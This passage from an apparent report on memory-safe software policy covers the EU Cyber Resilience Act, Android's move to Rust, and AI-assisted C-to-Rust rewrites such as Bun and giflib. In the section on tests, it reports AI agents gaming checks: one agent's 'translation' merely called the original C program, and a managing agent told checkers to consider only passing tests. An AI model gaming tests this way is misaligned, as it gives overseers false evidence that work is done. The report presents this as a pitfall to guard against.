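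The Act specifies how secure a product must be but lets the maker choose the tools, so it does not require memory-safe languages. Some critics had wanted the US agencies to ask for outcomes in the same way. A company can keep using C++ if it can show that its product's security is appropriate to the risks. How demanding this requirement is will depend on how national authorities enforce it and on technical standards, since makers who follow those standards are presumed to comply.

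The duty to provide free updates may encourage memory safety more than the general requirements. A maker that leaves a vulnerability class in its product will have to keep finding and fixing those vulnerabilities for years and distribute the patches free. This makes unsafe code more expensive to keep, so a rewrite pays for itself sooner. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is weaker on its own because a company could comply by not looking hard for them, but the testing duty limits that.

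#### The reporting duty

One part of the Act, its reporting requirements, has applied since September 11, 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The same first two deadlines apply to severe security incidents, with a final report due within a month.

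A maker files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was ready in time (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The report goes to a national response team, which forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available (ENISA, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities via the Single Reporting Platform*, 2026). Organizations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing a product.

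The duty applies even to products that went on sale before the Act, so a maker has to know what is inside software it shipped years ago. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief, told The IT Nerd (2026), in *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates*, that many companies lack an accurate inventory of their software and know little about the outside components in it. McConnell works for Finite State, which sells product security tools, but the federal study of open-source dependencies found the same kind of hidden code. If companies build inventories to meet the 24-hour deadline, the Act will have brought about a practice that American officials had mostly just encouraged.

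Companies send these reports to authorities, and customers do not see them automatically. In exceptional circumstances, authorities can delay sharing them even with one another, because details of an unpatched flaw would help other attackers. The reports should still give regulators a record that does not depend on which successes a company chooses to publicize. After three months, it is too early to know how many companies are complying.

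The Commission has filled in some details since the Act passed, including a December 2025 regulation on when national teams may delay sharing a report. But the reporting duty began on the date set in the Act, and in August 2026 The IT Nerd still gave December 2027 as the final deadline.

### How long each rule lasts

| Rule | Proposed or issued | First duty on makers or agencies | Status in December 2026 |
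|---|---|---|---|
| US attestation memorandum | September 2022 | December 2022 for agencies' software inventories, June 2024 for the first attestations | Rescinded in January 2026 |
| US contract rule with sample checks | January 2025 | Never | Canceled in June 2025 |
| British device law | November 2021 | April 2024 | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 2022 | September 2026 | Reporting in force, main duties due in December 2027 |

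OMB could create the attestation requirement by memorandum because it needed no vote in Congress, and Vought could end it the same way in a single day. The EU took four years to impose its first duty on makers, and changing the Act requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The American memorandum was issued the day before the Act was proposed and withdrawn more than seven months before Europe's reporting duty began.

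As an intermediate option, the US government could have added attestation to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, where adding or removing a requirement normally takes a published proposal and public comment. Officials opened a case to do this in 2023, but Davis Wright Tremaine reported in 2026 that the case was still open, with an unclear future. If they had finished it, Vought could not have removed the requirement with a memorandum alone. The Biden administration did not adopt its most durable measure until its last week.

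A rule that is easy to withdraw also has an advantage if it turns out to be bad. A flawed statute can burden companies for years before legislators correct it, and the EU will have trouble adjusting quickly if the Act proves too strict for small manufacturers. The memorandum also reached software suppliers more than two years before the Act did, so legislation, the slower method, left a long period with no duties.

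Two European laws are a small sample, and neither has faced a government determined to repeal it. Britain changed governments in July 2024, a little over two months after its password ban took effect, and the new government kept the ban. But avoiding default passwords costs so little that few companies had a reason to lobby against the law. Rules that are expensive to follow are more vulnerable, even when they are statutes. The EU has twice postponed its 2023 law against products linked to deforestation, after companies and trading partners objected that they were not ready. The most expensive duties in the Cyber Resilience Act do not apply until December 2027, so software makers still have time to make the same argument.

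## Google's move to Rust in Android

Google began moving Android to memory-safe languages around 2019. No law required this, and the NSA didn't publish its first guidance on the subject until three years later. Google has since reported how many memory safety vulnerabilities Android has and how the change affected its programmers' work. This makes Android the best-measured case of a large software maker adopting these languages, though most of the measurements are Google's own.

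Android's upper layers already used Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe. Its lower layers, which control the hardware and need predictable speed, were written in C and C++. In April 2021, Google (2021) announced that programmers could use Rust in those layers. It intended Rust for new code, because rewriting tens of millions of old lines would not have been feasible even if every Android engineer had worked on it.

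According to Google (2022), Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust by late 2022, including new components that store cryptographic keys and run short-range radio. Rust made up about 21 percent of the new low-level code in Android 13, released that year, and memory-safe languages made up more than half of all new code. Most of the old code is still there, and the Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety* puts C, C++ and similar languages at over 70 percent of the platform's code.

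### Why old code can stay

Android's old C and C++ code can become safer without being rewritten, because people keep finding and fixing its flaws and add few new ones if they rarely change it. Google's engineers found that about half of Android's memory safety bugs were less than a year old.

If developers are equally likely to fix any given flaw in the coming year, however long it has been there, the lifetimes of flaws follow an exponential distribution. With a mean lifetime of T years, the share of flaws still present after t years is e^(-t/T), where e is about 2.718. As long as the number of lines stays the same, the density of flaws (the number per thousand or per million lines) falls in the same proportion.

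If T is 2.5 years, developers remove about a third of the remaining flaws each year. A million new lines that start with 100 flaws will have about 14 after five years (100 × exp(-5/2.5)). New code therefore has about 7.4 times the flaw density of five-year-old code (exp(2)).

The exponential assumption has good support. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. They knew which change had introduced the flaw for 1,171 of them. For the rest, they inferred the date from the fix and the project's history, a method that can be off by years for a single flaw but works well for averages. An exponential curve closely fit the lifetimes up to about 11.5 years, which covers 94 percent of the vulnerabilities. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years, which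 gives a factor of 3.4 for five-year-old code. Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, they found no significant difference between types of vulnerability, so the overall mean is a reasonable guide to memory-safety flaws.

*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) provides an independent check for Android itself. It traced 549 fixed vulnerabilities back through the code's history and estimated their mean lifetime at between 883 and 1,350 days. A T of 2.5 years is near the low end of that range. The last column below applies the formula to each estimate.

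| Software | Mean lifetime of a vulnerability | Factor by which density is lower after five years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 7.1 years | 2.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 2.9 |
| All 11 open-source projects | 4.1 years | 3.4 |
| Android, high estimate | 3.7 years | 3.9 |
| Android, low estimate | 2.4 years | 7.9 |
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 11 |

Google's observation about young bugs suggests even faster decay. If a project adds code at a steady rate and T is 2.5 years, only a third of the flaws found in a given year will be less than a year old. Half would be that young if T were about 1.4 years, although a fast-growing codebase would also raise the share.

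All these estimates leave out flaws that nobody has found. Alexopoulos and colleagues also noticed that the mean lifetime of fixed vulnerabilities was rising by about 43 days a year. They thought the projects were probably adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them, because the distribution of lifetimes kept its exponential shape as the mean grew. They considered a more optimistic explanation less likely, that developers had dealt with the recent flaws and were working through much older ones.

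The record of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited its code for years, is also mixed. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied fifteen versions of it and found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer flaws in the oldest code over time. But that code made up 61 percent of the lines at the end of the study and accounted for 62 percent of the vulnerabilities reported during it, so over the whole period it was not clearly safer per line than the code added later.

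### Google's simulation

Google (2024) illustrated the strategy by simulating a growing codebase written mostly in memory-unsafe languages, with a constant flow of new memory safety vulnerabilities. In the simulation, developers gradually switch to memory-safe languages for new features and leave existing code mostly untouched except for bug fixes. Because the switch is gradual, the amount of memory-unsafe code keeps growing, but the number of memory safety vulnerabilities still falls.

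Separating new code from old explains that result. Suppose a hypothetical maker's new C++ adds 100 flaws a year. With T at 2.5 years, the stock settles at 250 flaws, because developers then find and remove 100 a year. If the maker halves the amount of new C++ it writes, developers will find about 68 flaws a year after two and a half years and 57 after five. The rate then levels off at 50, because the maker is still adding 50 a year. T affects only how quickly the rate reaches that level, which depends on the amount of new unsafe code.

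The strategy therefore depends on programmers writing less C and C++. A software maker that adds Rust but keeps writing as much C++ as before would see no improvement. The strategy also depends on old code changing fairly little, because every fix or new feature in an old component can introduce a flaw, and the flaws in heavily edited code will resemble those in new code.

### Fewer memory safety vulnerabilities

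Memory safety vulnerabilities made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. Jeff Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share had fallen below 20 percent for the first time. He published the figure in November, before the full year's data were in, but expected it to change little.

Memory safety's share of vulnerabilities can fall because other flaws rise, so the absolute numbers are important. Google counted 223 memory safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022. OffSeq's *Rust Adoption Drives Android Memory Safety Bugs Below 20% for First Time*, a page on a security news aggregator, puts the 2024 count at under 50. Dividing each count by that year's share gives a rough total, and subtracting the count from the total gives an estimate of the other vulnerabilities.

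| Year | Memory safety share | Memory safety vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 | About 70 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 | About 150 |
| 2024 | 24% | Under 50 | Under 160 |
| 2025 | Under 20% | – | – |

Memory safety vulnerabilities did fall, but their share of all vulnerabilities fell partly because other vulnerabilities roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. If the others had stayed at 70, the memory safety share in 2022 would have been 55 percent instead of 36. Google acknowledged that each monthly security bulletin still listed about 20 vulnerabilities, much as it had four years earlier.

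However, flaws unrelated to memory safety were generally less dangerous. In 2022, memory safety vulnerabilities were 36 percent of all vulnerabilities but 86 percent of those rated most severe and 89 percent of those that attackers could exploit remotely. A typical flaw in Android's Java code, such as a way around one permission check, exposes a specific set of information and usually works only if the attacker's code is already on the phone.

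Memory safety vulnerabilities fell faster than decay alone can explain. If Google had stopped writing C and C++ in 2019, the formula would predict 67 of them in 2022 with T at 2.5 years, or 107 with T at 4.1. The actual count was between the two, at 85, even though Google was still writing a good deal of C and C++ that year. Something else must have helped, unless people were reporting a smaller share of the flaws.

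Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here's why* reports that Google's engineers similarly said the results were better than their simulation had predicted, and suggested that their work on the old code might be the reason. During the same years, Google increased its fuzzing and introduced a hardened memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs. Google argued in 2022 that such tools could not account for the whole change, because other projects used them without seeing a comparable shift. That is a fair reason to give the new languages much of the credit, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

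### Old flaws in 2026

As of early December, Google does not appear to have published the share of Android vulnerabilities in 2026 that were memory safety bugs. The monthly totals vary too much to substitute for it. Android's October update fixed 25 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*). The November update fixed more than 200 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), close to the number Google used to fix in a year. A jump that large in one month reflects how people find and release fixes more than it reflects the quality of recent code.

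A change across the software industry is more troubling for the decay argument. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined a decade of public vulnerability records and found that the number of new CVEs more than doubled in 2026. Among flaws whose age they could determine, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. They consider this consistent with the arrival of AI systems that search for vulnerabilities, although few records name the tool that found the flaw.

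According to the formula, about 9 percent of flaws should survive for ten years if T is 4.1 years, and under 2 percent if T is 2.5. But researchers calculated those lifetimes from the flaws that people and their tools had found. Flaws too subtle for the old methods would have stayed in the code without affecting the averages. If AI tools can now find them, some old code was never as safe as its few reported flaws suggested, and attackers can use the same tools.

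Lbath and colleagues still rate the evidence for memory-safe languages as strong, higher than for any of the other 14 defenses they graded, and Android is their main example. But they note that this evidence is about new code. A software maker that followed Google's strategy added fewer memory safety vulnerabilities, which was worthwhile no matter how many remained undiscovered in the old code. The strategy also involved waiting for the old code to improve, which now looks riskier, and Google has begun using AI to rewrite some old libraries.

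### Less rework than C++

Google chose Rust for security. Vander Stoep calls its effect on the speed of development the biggest surprise.

Android programmers submit each change for colleagues to review, and often revise it several times before the team accepts it. If the change causes trouble afterwards, the team may roll it back, meaning that it removes the change from the codebase. A rollback can hold up other teams and usually leads to more rework and another review. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ at each of these steps:

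- Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size.
- They spent about 25 percent less time in review.
- Among medium and large changes, the team rolled back Rust changes about one-quarter as often.

The gap in rollback rates between Rust and C++ had widened from a year earlier, when Google described Rust's rate as less than half that of C++. The gap in revisions had been consistent since 2023.

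The comparison has some sensible controls. Vander Stoep grouped changes by size, excluded code from outside projects, and counted only changes by Android platform developers, many of whom contribute in both languages. A line of Rust does slightly more than a line of C++, so matching changes by length, if anything, slightly favors C++. Vander Stoep also followed the trend as more programmers took up Rust, because an advantage that came only from a few early enthusiasts should have shrunk.

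None of these controls accounts for differences in the tasks. Google mostly uses Rust for new components, whose developers can choose a clean design, while many C++ changes must fit into old code that few people fully understand. A new component might pass review sooner and cause fewer problems after release than a change to old code, even if both were in the same language. Programmers who volunteer for a new language may also be more capable or more careful, and the overlap between the Rust and C++ groups would not remove that difference. A fairer test would assign similar new components to Rust or C++ at random, or at least compare changes to components of the same age.

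The measurements also begin when a programmer submits a change. With Rust, much of the work comes earlier, in getting the program to compile, so some of the time saved in review may have gone into preparing the change. Even so, a mistake that a programmer fixes alone usually takes less work than one that also involves a reviewer, and much less than one that leads to a rollback.

Google's figures leave out most of the work involved in the transition. By April 2021, its engineers had spent 18 months adding support for Rust, which meant maintaining new compilers and other tools, updating the tests and training developers. They expected the wider rollout to take several more years. ITPro's *Google devs ditched C++ for Rust* describes a survey of Google developers in which a third said that learning the language had taken three to four months or longer. Almost a third said they were still not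 as good in Rust as in their previous languages. But more than half found Rust code easier to review, and 85 percent were more confident that it was correct.

The savings also took time. Review times improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team had become more expert in Rust. A company that judged the project after two years would have seen mostly costs. Google has not published a total for those costs, so outsiders can't calculate whether or when faster reviews alone repaid them. Still, the results are strong evidence that memory-safe code isn't always slower to produce.

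### The thousandfold claim

Vander Stoep also reports that Android's Rust code has more than 1,000 times fewer memory safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. The estimate for Rust is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, which gives a calculated ratio of 5,000.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. It was in code marked "unsafe", which is exempt from some of Rust's checks. Google found it before any public release. Android's hardened allocator would also have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw, because it places inaccessible memory next to large buffers, and a program that overflows into that memory crashes.

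The claim rests on a count of one, but small-sample error is not its main problem. If flaws turn up independently at a constant rate, a count of one is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true average between 0.025 and 5.6. Rust's density would then be between 0.005 and 1.1 flaws per million lines, and the ratio between 900 and 200,000. The claimed ratio of "more than 1,000" is near the cautious end of this range.

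The count may already be two. In December 2025, a month after Vander Stoep's post, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux developer who posts as gregkh (2025), announced the first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel. According to It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*, the flaw was in a Rust version of Binder, the driver that lets parts of Android communicate. Two operations could change the same list at once, which could crash the system but not let an attacker take it over. If Vander Stoep's 5 million lines include kernel code, which they may not, the low end of the range falls from 900 to about 700. On the day of the announcement, kernel developers also issued 159 CVEs for C code, which makes up far more of the kernel.

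The age of the code makes a larger difference. Android had 1.5 million lines of Rust in late 2022 and about 5 million three years later, so most of its Rust is less than three years old. Google's figure for C and C++ comes from code that people have searched for much longer. If the average line of Rust is two years old and T is 4.1 years, people will have found only about 39 percent of the flaws in Android's Rust. Allowing for the undiscovered flaws lowers the ratio from 5,000 to roughly 1,900, and the low end of the range from 900 to about 350.

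The figure for C and C++ is the weakest part of the comparison. In 2022, Google said that "many" components had more than one memory safety vulnerability per thousand lines, such as those that handle media, Bluetooth and short-range radio. Attackers can reach these components easily, so people search them hard for flaws. The figure can hardly be an average for all of Android's C and C++. At that density, 20 million lines would have had 20,000 of these vulnerabilities, and Google would have needed about 90 years to report them all at the 2019 rate of 223 a year. Google may also count flaws that it fixes before release and never lists in a bulletin, but Vander Stoep does not say so.

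The ratio is much smaller with OpenBSD as the baseline. Ozment and Schechter found at most 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of new or changed code in OpenBSD. Android's Rust would be about 165 times better than that, or about 60 times better after the same allowance for age. But OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful, and far fewer people were looking for flaws in it, so this baseline probably makes C look safer than it usually is. The ratio could therefore be well under or well over 1,000, but the advantage is large with any reasonable baseline.

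The same numbers are evidence against a common objection to Rust, that programmers can switch off its protections. About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had vulnerabilities at the rate Google gives for C and C++, there would have been about 200, and even at OpenBSD's rate there would have been six or seven. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks do better because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them and because reviewers give them extra attention.

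### Why Google did it

Google had its own reasons to move Android to Rust. Help Net Security reports that the Android team did so because memory safety vulnerabilities were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. For some old C and C++ components, only a handful of people can write and review a fix, which then has to reach many phones. Memory safety bugs also cause a significant share of the crashes on users' devices.

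Rust also let Google use less sandboxing, which the company requires for C and C++ code that reads untrusted data. The new short-range radio code is in Rust, so Google could save several megabytes of memory by running it inside an existing process.

Google and its customers got these benefits whether or not other makers did the same. Google did not need the pledge, a purchasing condition or public criticism to start, and it started before it knew that reviews would get faster. Other makers can now look at Google's results before they decide, which reduces their risk, although a small company will find it harder to pay for 18 months of preparation. Makers that add little new code also gain less, because the strategy works by changing how new code is written.

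Makers may also be wrong about which practices are purely a burden. Google was already recording revisions, reviews and rollbacks, so it could discover that Rust saved time. Without those records, its managers might have kept assuming that memory safety slowed development.

But the case is weak evidence about whether companies would adopt a safety practice that burdens them without benefiting them. If Rust had left Android's crashes, patching costs and review times unchanged and protected only people outside the company, Google would have had much less reason to continue through the expensive early years.

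## AI-assisted rewriting and the falling cost of memory safety

Google left Android's old C and C++ code in place because rewriting it would have taken more engineers than the company had. Other software makers faced the same problem. *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry) says that moving even a moderately sized C codebase to Rust typically took several person-years of work by scarce, expensive specialists. During 2025 and 2026, AI coding models lowered this cost enough that some makers rewrote whole programs they had expected to keep.

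### The giflib library

Many programs use giflib, a C library, to read and write GIF images. Attackers target image libraries because they process untrusted files, and a malformed file can trigger a buffer overflow. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to rewrite giflib in Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), Google's security team automated the migration and kept the new library compatible with the old one.

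Differential fuzzing means giving the old and new versions of a library the same strange inputs and comparing the results. A fuzzer might take a valid GIF, change the bytes that record its width, and pass the damaged file to both versions. If the C version returns a picture and the Rust version returns an error, the team has a specific file to investigate.

InfoQ reports that the Rust version was about as fast as the original, but that AI translations needed continuing human oversight. One reason is that a fuzzer can find a difference between the two versions without showing which is right. For example, if a file makes the C library overflow a buffer, the Rust library should behave differently.

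*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect translation as one that gives the same output as the C program on every input that causes no memory errors in the C program. On inputs that do cause memory errors, the translation doesn't have to match the C program, and the Rust compiler's rules prevent memory corruption.

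Any test suite covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and AI translators often passed every test they were given but failed on other inputs. Li and colleagues therefore used two AI agents, one to translate the program and the other to build a fuzzer that searches for inputs on which the original and the translation produce different outputs. Each such input becomes a new test for the translator to pass. On six small programs, a weaker model using this method passed 98.2 percent of the validation tests, compared with 94.7 percent for a stronger model working alone. The method assumes that the program does one thing at a time and always gives the same output for the same input, which rules out a lot of commercial software.

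The programs in that study averaged 473 lines. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, translated six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each translation cost between $460 and $1,780 and needed a person to step in at most 11 times, for about five minutes each. All six passed every test given to the system, but only 62 to 92 percent of the tests withheld from it, so the worst translation would have needed much more work before anyone could rely on it. Five of the six were also 28 to 51 percent slower than the C originals on a typical test, though nobody had tried to speed them up.

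The security results were better. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, before translating it to Rust. After the translation, none of the 20 could corrupt memory. The translation eliminated 14 and turned four others into less dangerous failures, such as crashes. The remaining two still let an attacker crash the program by exhausting its stack space, which Rust does not prevent.

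### Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Despite constant fuzzing, his team kept finding use-after-free bugs and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he was "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes in Bun".

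In May 2026, Sumner used AI to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, so his account also advertises his employer's product. But Bun's code is public, so outsiders can check much of what he reports.

Sumner first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. The model then worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, and Sumner tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume it was wrong. When the same kind of mistake recurred, he changed the instructions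 instead of fixing the code by hand.

The first full draft did not compile, and one stage produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Once the program ran, the model kept working until all of Bun's existing tests passed on every supported system. Sumner also checked that the tests were really running.

The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. If each cost $200,000, the total would have been $600,000, or $1.12 per line, which is less than four times the direct cost of using AI.

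The reduction in time, by a factor of about 33, mattered more. Sumner's team could not have gone a year without improving the product for its users, and he says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. The 2025 column on memory safety, which had 21 co-authors, also gave most weight to opportunity cost. However, the 11 days do not include the cleanup. Eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version was still a pre-release, and the team had put it through 11 rounds of AI security review.

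The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, all of which the team has fixed. In one case, the original Zig code added a file to a list as part of a check. The Rust translation looked nearly identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from release builds, so the file was never added. Developers' test builds kept the check and worked normally.

Sumner also reports 128 bugs fixed and speed gains of 2 to 5 percent, though some of the improvement came from other work done at the same time. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are in unsafe blocks, often because Bun still relies on C and C++ libraries.

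### Good tests and an exact reference

*CodeMeepo*, a 2026 paper on AI code migration, reports practitioners' view that proving the new code behaves like the old costs more than writing it. Cheap AI translation therefore helps most where checking is already inexpensive.

Bun had an unusual advantage because its tests are in TypeScript, not Zig, and could run unchanged on both versions. On Linux alone, they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Ladybird, a new web browser, set an even stricter standard by requiring the Rust and C++ versions of part of its JavaScript engine to produce identical output, byte for byte. Its founder, Andreas Kling, quoted in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026), directed AI tools through hundreds of small steps to translate the code.

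| Project | Size | Time | Cost of AI use | Comparison with the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six interpreters (Wang and colleagues) | 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C each | 28 to 90 hours each | $460 to $1,780 each | Supplied tests, then unseen ones |
| Part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine | About 25,000 lines of Rust | Two weeks | – | Identical output |
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 | The same test suite |

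Tests are less useful if the AI can get around them. When Wang and colleagues asked their system to translate the largest interpreter in one step, the translating agent wrote a program that just called the original C version. On a second attempt, the agent managing the work told the checkers to look only at tests that already passed. Breaking the job into smaller stages avoided both problems.

*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* concludes that a rewrite like Bun's needs a motivated engineer who knows the code, a very strong test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well the rewrite will work. Many old products have none of these. At Bun's price, the AI work to rewrite a billion lines of code would cost about $310 million. Large makers could afford that between them, but most of those lines would not have tests as good as Bun's.

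### Ubuntu's new mistakes

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has replaced its basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files with Rust versions from the uutils project. Volunteers began that project years before AI could write much code, so it is evidence about rewriting in general. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that Ubuntu switched most of the commands in version 25.10 and the last three in 26.10.

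The security firm Zellic audited the Rust code in two rounds and found 113 issues. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, disclosed 44 CVEs, none of which was a memory safety vulnerability. In one, the delete command could bypass the safeguard against erasing the whole system. In another, a mistyped command to stop one process could stop every process the user was allowed to control. Other flaws let an attacker swap a file after a program had checked it but before the program used it. Canonical kept the old copy, move and delete commands in its long-term release, 26.04, because eight of these file-swapping bugs were still open.

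The old C commands had been used and repaired for decades, and a rewrite can lose forgotten fixes. If those commands had few memory safety vulnerabilities left, the switch could have made Ubuntu temporarily less secure. This is a good reason to start with code such as image libraries, where memory errors are common and dangerous.

An AI-assisted audit of Rust packages (Openwall, 2026) found similar problems, including ordinary logic errors and inputs that crash a program or make it extremely slow. A few of the flaws were in how the packages used unsafe code.

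### Maintainers who did not write the code

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before being able to explain, change or maintain it safely. One developer in the study described a review backlog that arose because colleagues produced changes faster than anyone could read them. AI-written code can also be hard for AI tools to work with. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four leading coding agents and found that they completed up to 13.1 percent fewer tasks when building on other agents' code than when building on code written by people.

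AI wrote nearly all of Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz used the time zones recorded in the project's history to attribute only 88 of 6,755 changes to Sumner. Sumner responds that the Rust follows the Zig so closely that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new code.

That is plausible, but Zig code often uses memory in ways that Rust forbids, so a close translation leaves more unsafe blocks to clean up later. Wang and colleagues let their agents reorganize the programs and got Rust with no unsafe blocks, but a maintainer of the C version would have more to relearn.

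Maćkowski and Grzelak (2026), in *Rewriting in Rust*, describe several rewrites that failed, including an attempt to connect curl, a common tool for transferring data, to a Rust library. They recommend replacing code gradually in almost every case. Their examples help balance the success stories, since companies seldom publish long posts about rewrites they abandoned.

### TRACTOR and public money

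CISA and its partners mostly tried to persuade software makers to accept the cost of memory safety. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried to reduce that cost. Its TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust) funds research on translating code automatically, using both AI and older methods.

The best-known rewrites of 2026 relied on general-purpose coding models instead of specialized translators. Bradley and Sastry had expected this, and argued against spending heavily on specialized tools because general-purpose models would soon do much of the work. They asked for $100 million to secure 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030, with most of the effort going into choosing libraries, checking translations and persuading users to switch. Their budget of $1 a line is about three times what Bun spent per line on AI.

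Public money could matter most for libraries that many companies use but only a few volunteers maintain, because no single company gains enough to pay for the whole rewrite. Private companies also fund some of this research. Canonical, for example, is paying for a PhD at the University of Bristol on translating Ubuntu's security tools (Daws, 2026, *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation*).

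### Pressure or price

Suppose a software maker would gain B from switching to a memory-safe language and would have to pay C. If it refuses, it expects to lose P through fines, lost sales or embarrassment. It will switch when B + P > C. The government campaigns tried to raise P, while AI lowered C.

The timing suggests that lower cost, more than American government pressure, explains the recent rewrites, which appeared when that pressure was at its weakest. In January 2026, the deadline for memory safety roadmaps passed without visible consequences, and the White House withdrew the attestation requirement. Ladybird announced its translation in February, Sumner merged Bun's in May, and news of giflib's came in September. European law might have influenced some companies, since the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start in December 2027.

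The adopters' own reasons also suggest that they already saw a benefit in rewriting their software but had been held back by the time or money it required. Sumner wanted to end the crashes and found he could do it in days. Kling had hoped for years to use another memory-safe language, Swift, and estimated that the Rust translation would have taken months by hand. GitHub's *How to choose the next safe step in application modernization* links to an account of moving the software behind its Copilot coding agent to 800,000 lines of Rust, which it says "wasn't affordable before agents".

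But GitHub's case also shows why a count of Rust projects exaggerates the spread of memory safety. According to Botmonster Tech, the old Copilot software was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (nikomatsakis, 2026) quotes a report that Meta's engineers wrote twice as much Rust in part of 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. According to the same report, TypeScript grew even faster, so some of the increase probably comes from AI producing more code of every kind. Programmers also choose Rust for its speed and because its strict compiler catches many of an AI agent's mistakes.

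AI tools that find flaws have a less certain effect. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the free web certificate service Let's Encrypt, expects some projects to be overwhelmed by vulnerability reports and to need languages that prevent whole classes of flaws. In Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*, the Linux developer says he values Rust because the compiler catches errors he would otherwise have to catch in review. But flaw-finding tools also make it cheaper to keep C and C++. ISRG guesses that well-funded projects could remove as many as 95 percent of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. A software maker that believed this might decide it no longer needed a rewrite.

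Official pressure may still have helped earlier. A company that wants to look like a leader has little reason to credit a regulator. The agencies also helped make memory safety a respectable use of money, and Li and colleagues cite demand from both governments and industry as a reason for their research.

Despite the lower cost, the owners of the largest C and C++ codebases have not yet committed to replacing them. In December 2025, the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt announced a goal of eliminating all of the company's C and C++ by 2030, then clarified that it was a research project. Microsoft said it had no plan to rewrite Windows 11 with AI. Rust makes up 0.39 percent of the Linux kernel. For products like these, B may be large, but checking a translation would be very expensive, and a single mistake could affect hundreds of millions of users.

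A falling cost can also make existing pressure more effective. No maker would agree to a year's work just because it was asked to, but a request may be enough when the work takes two weeks, and a maker that refuses will find it harder to argue that the change is impractical. When the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties take effect, makers will have this cheaper option, which the American campaigners could not offer in 2023.

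## Whether exploited software flaws declined

The campaigns aimed to leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit, but the number of exploited flaws has not fallen so far. Google's threat researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). This increase is weak evidence that the campaigns failed, because AI changed how people find and attack flaws during the same period, and the counts are hard to compare from year to year.

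### CISA's review of 2024 and 2025

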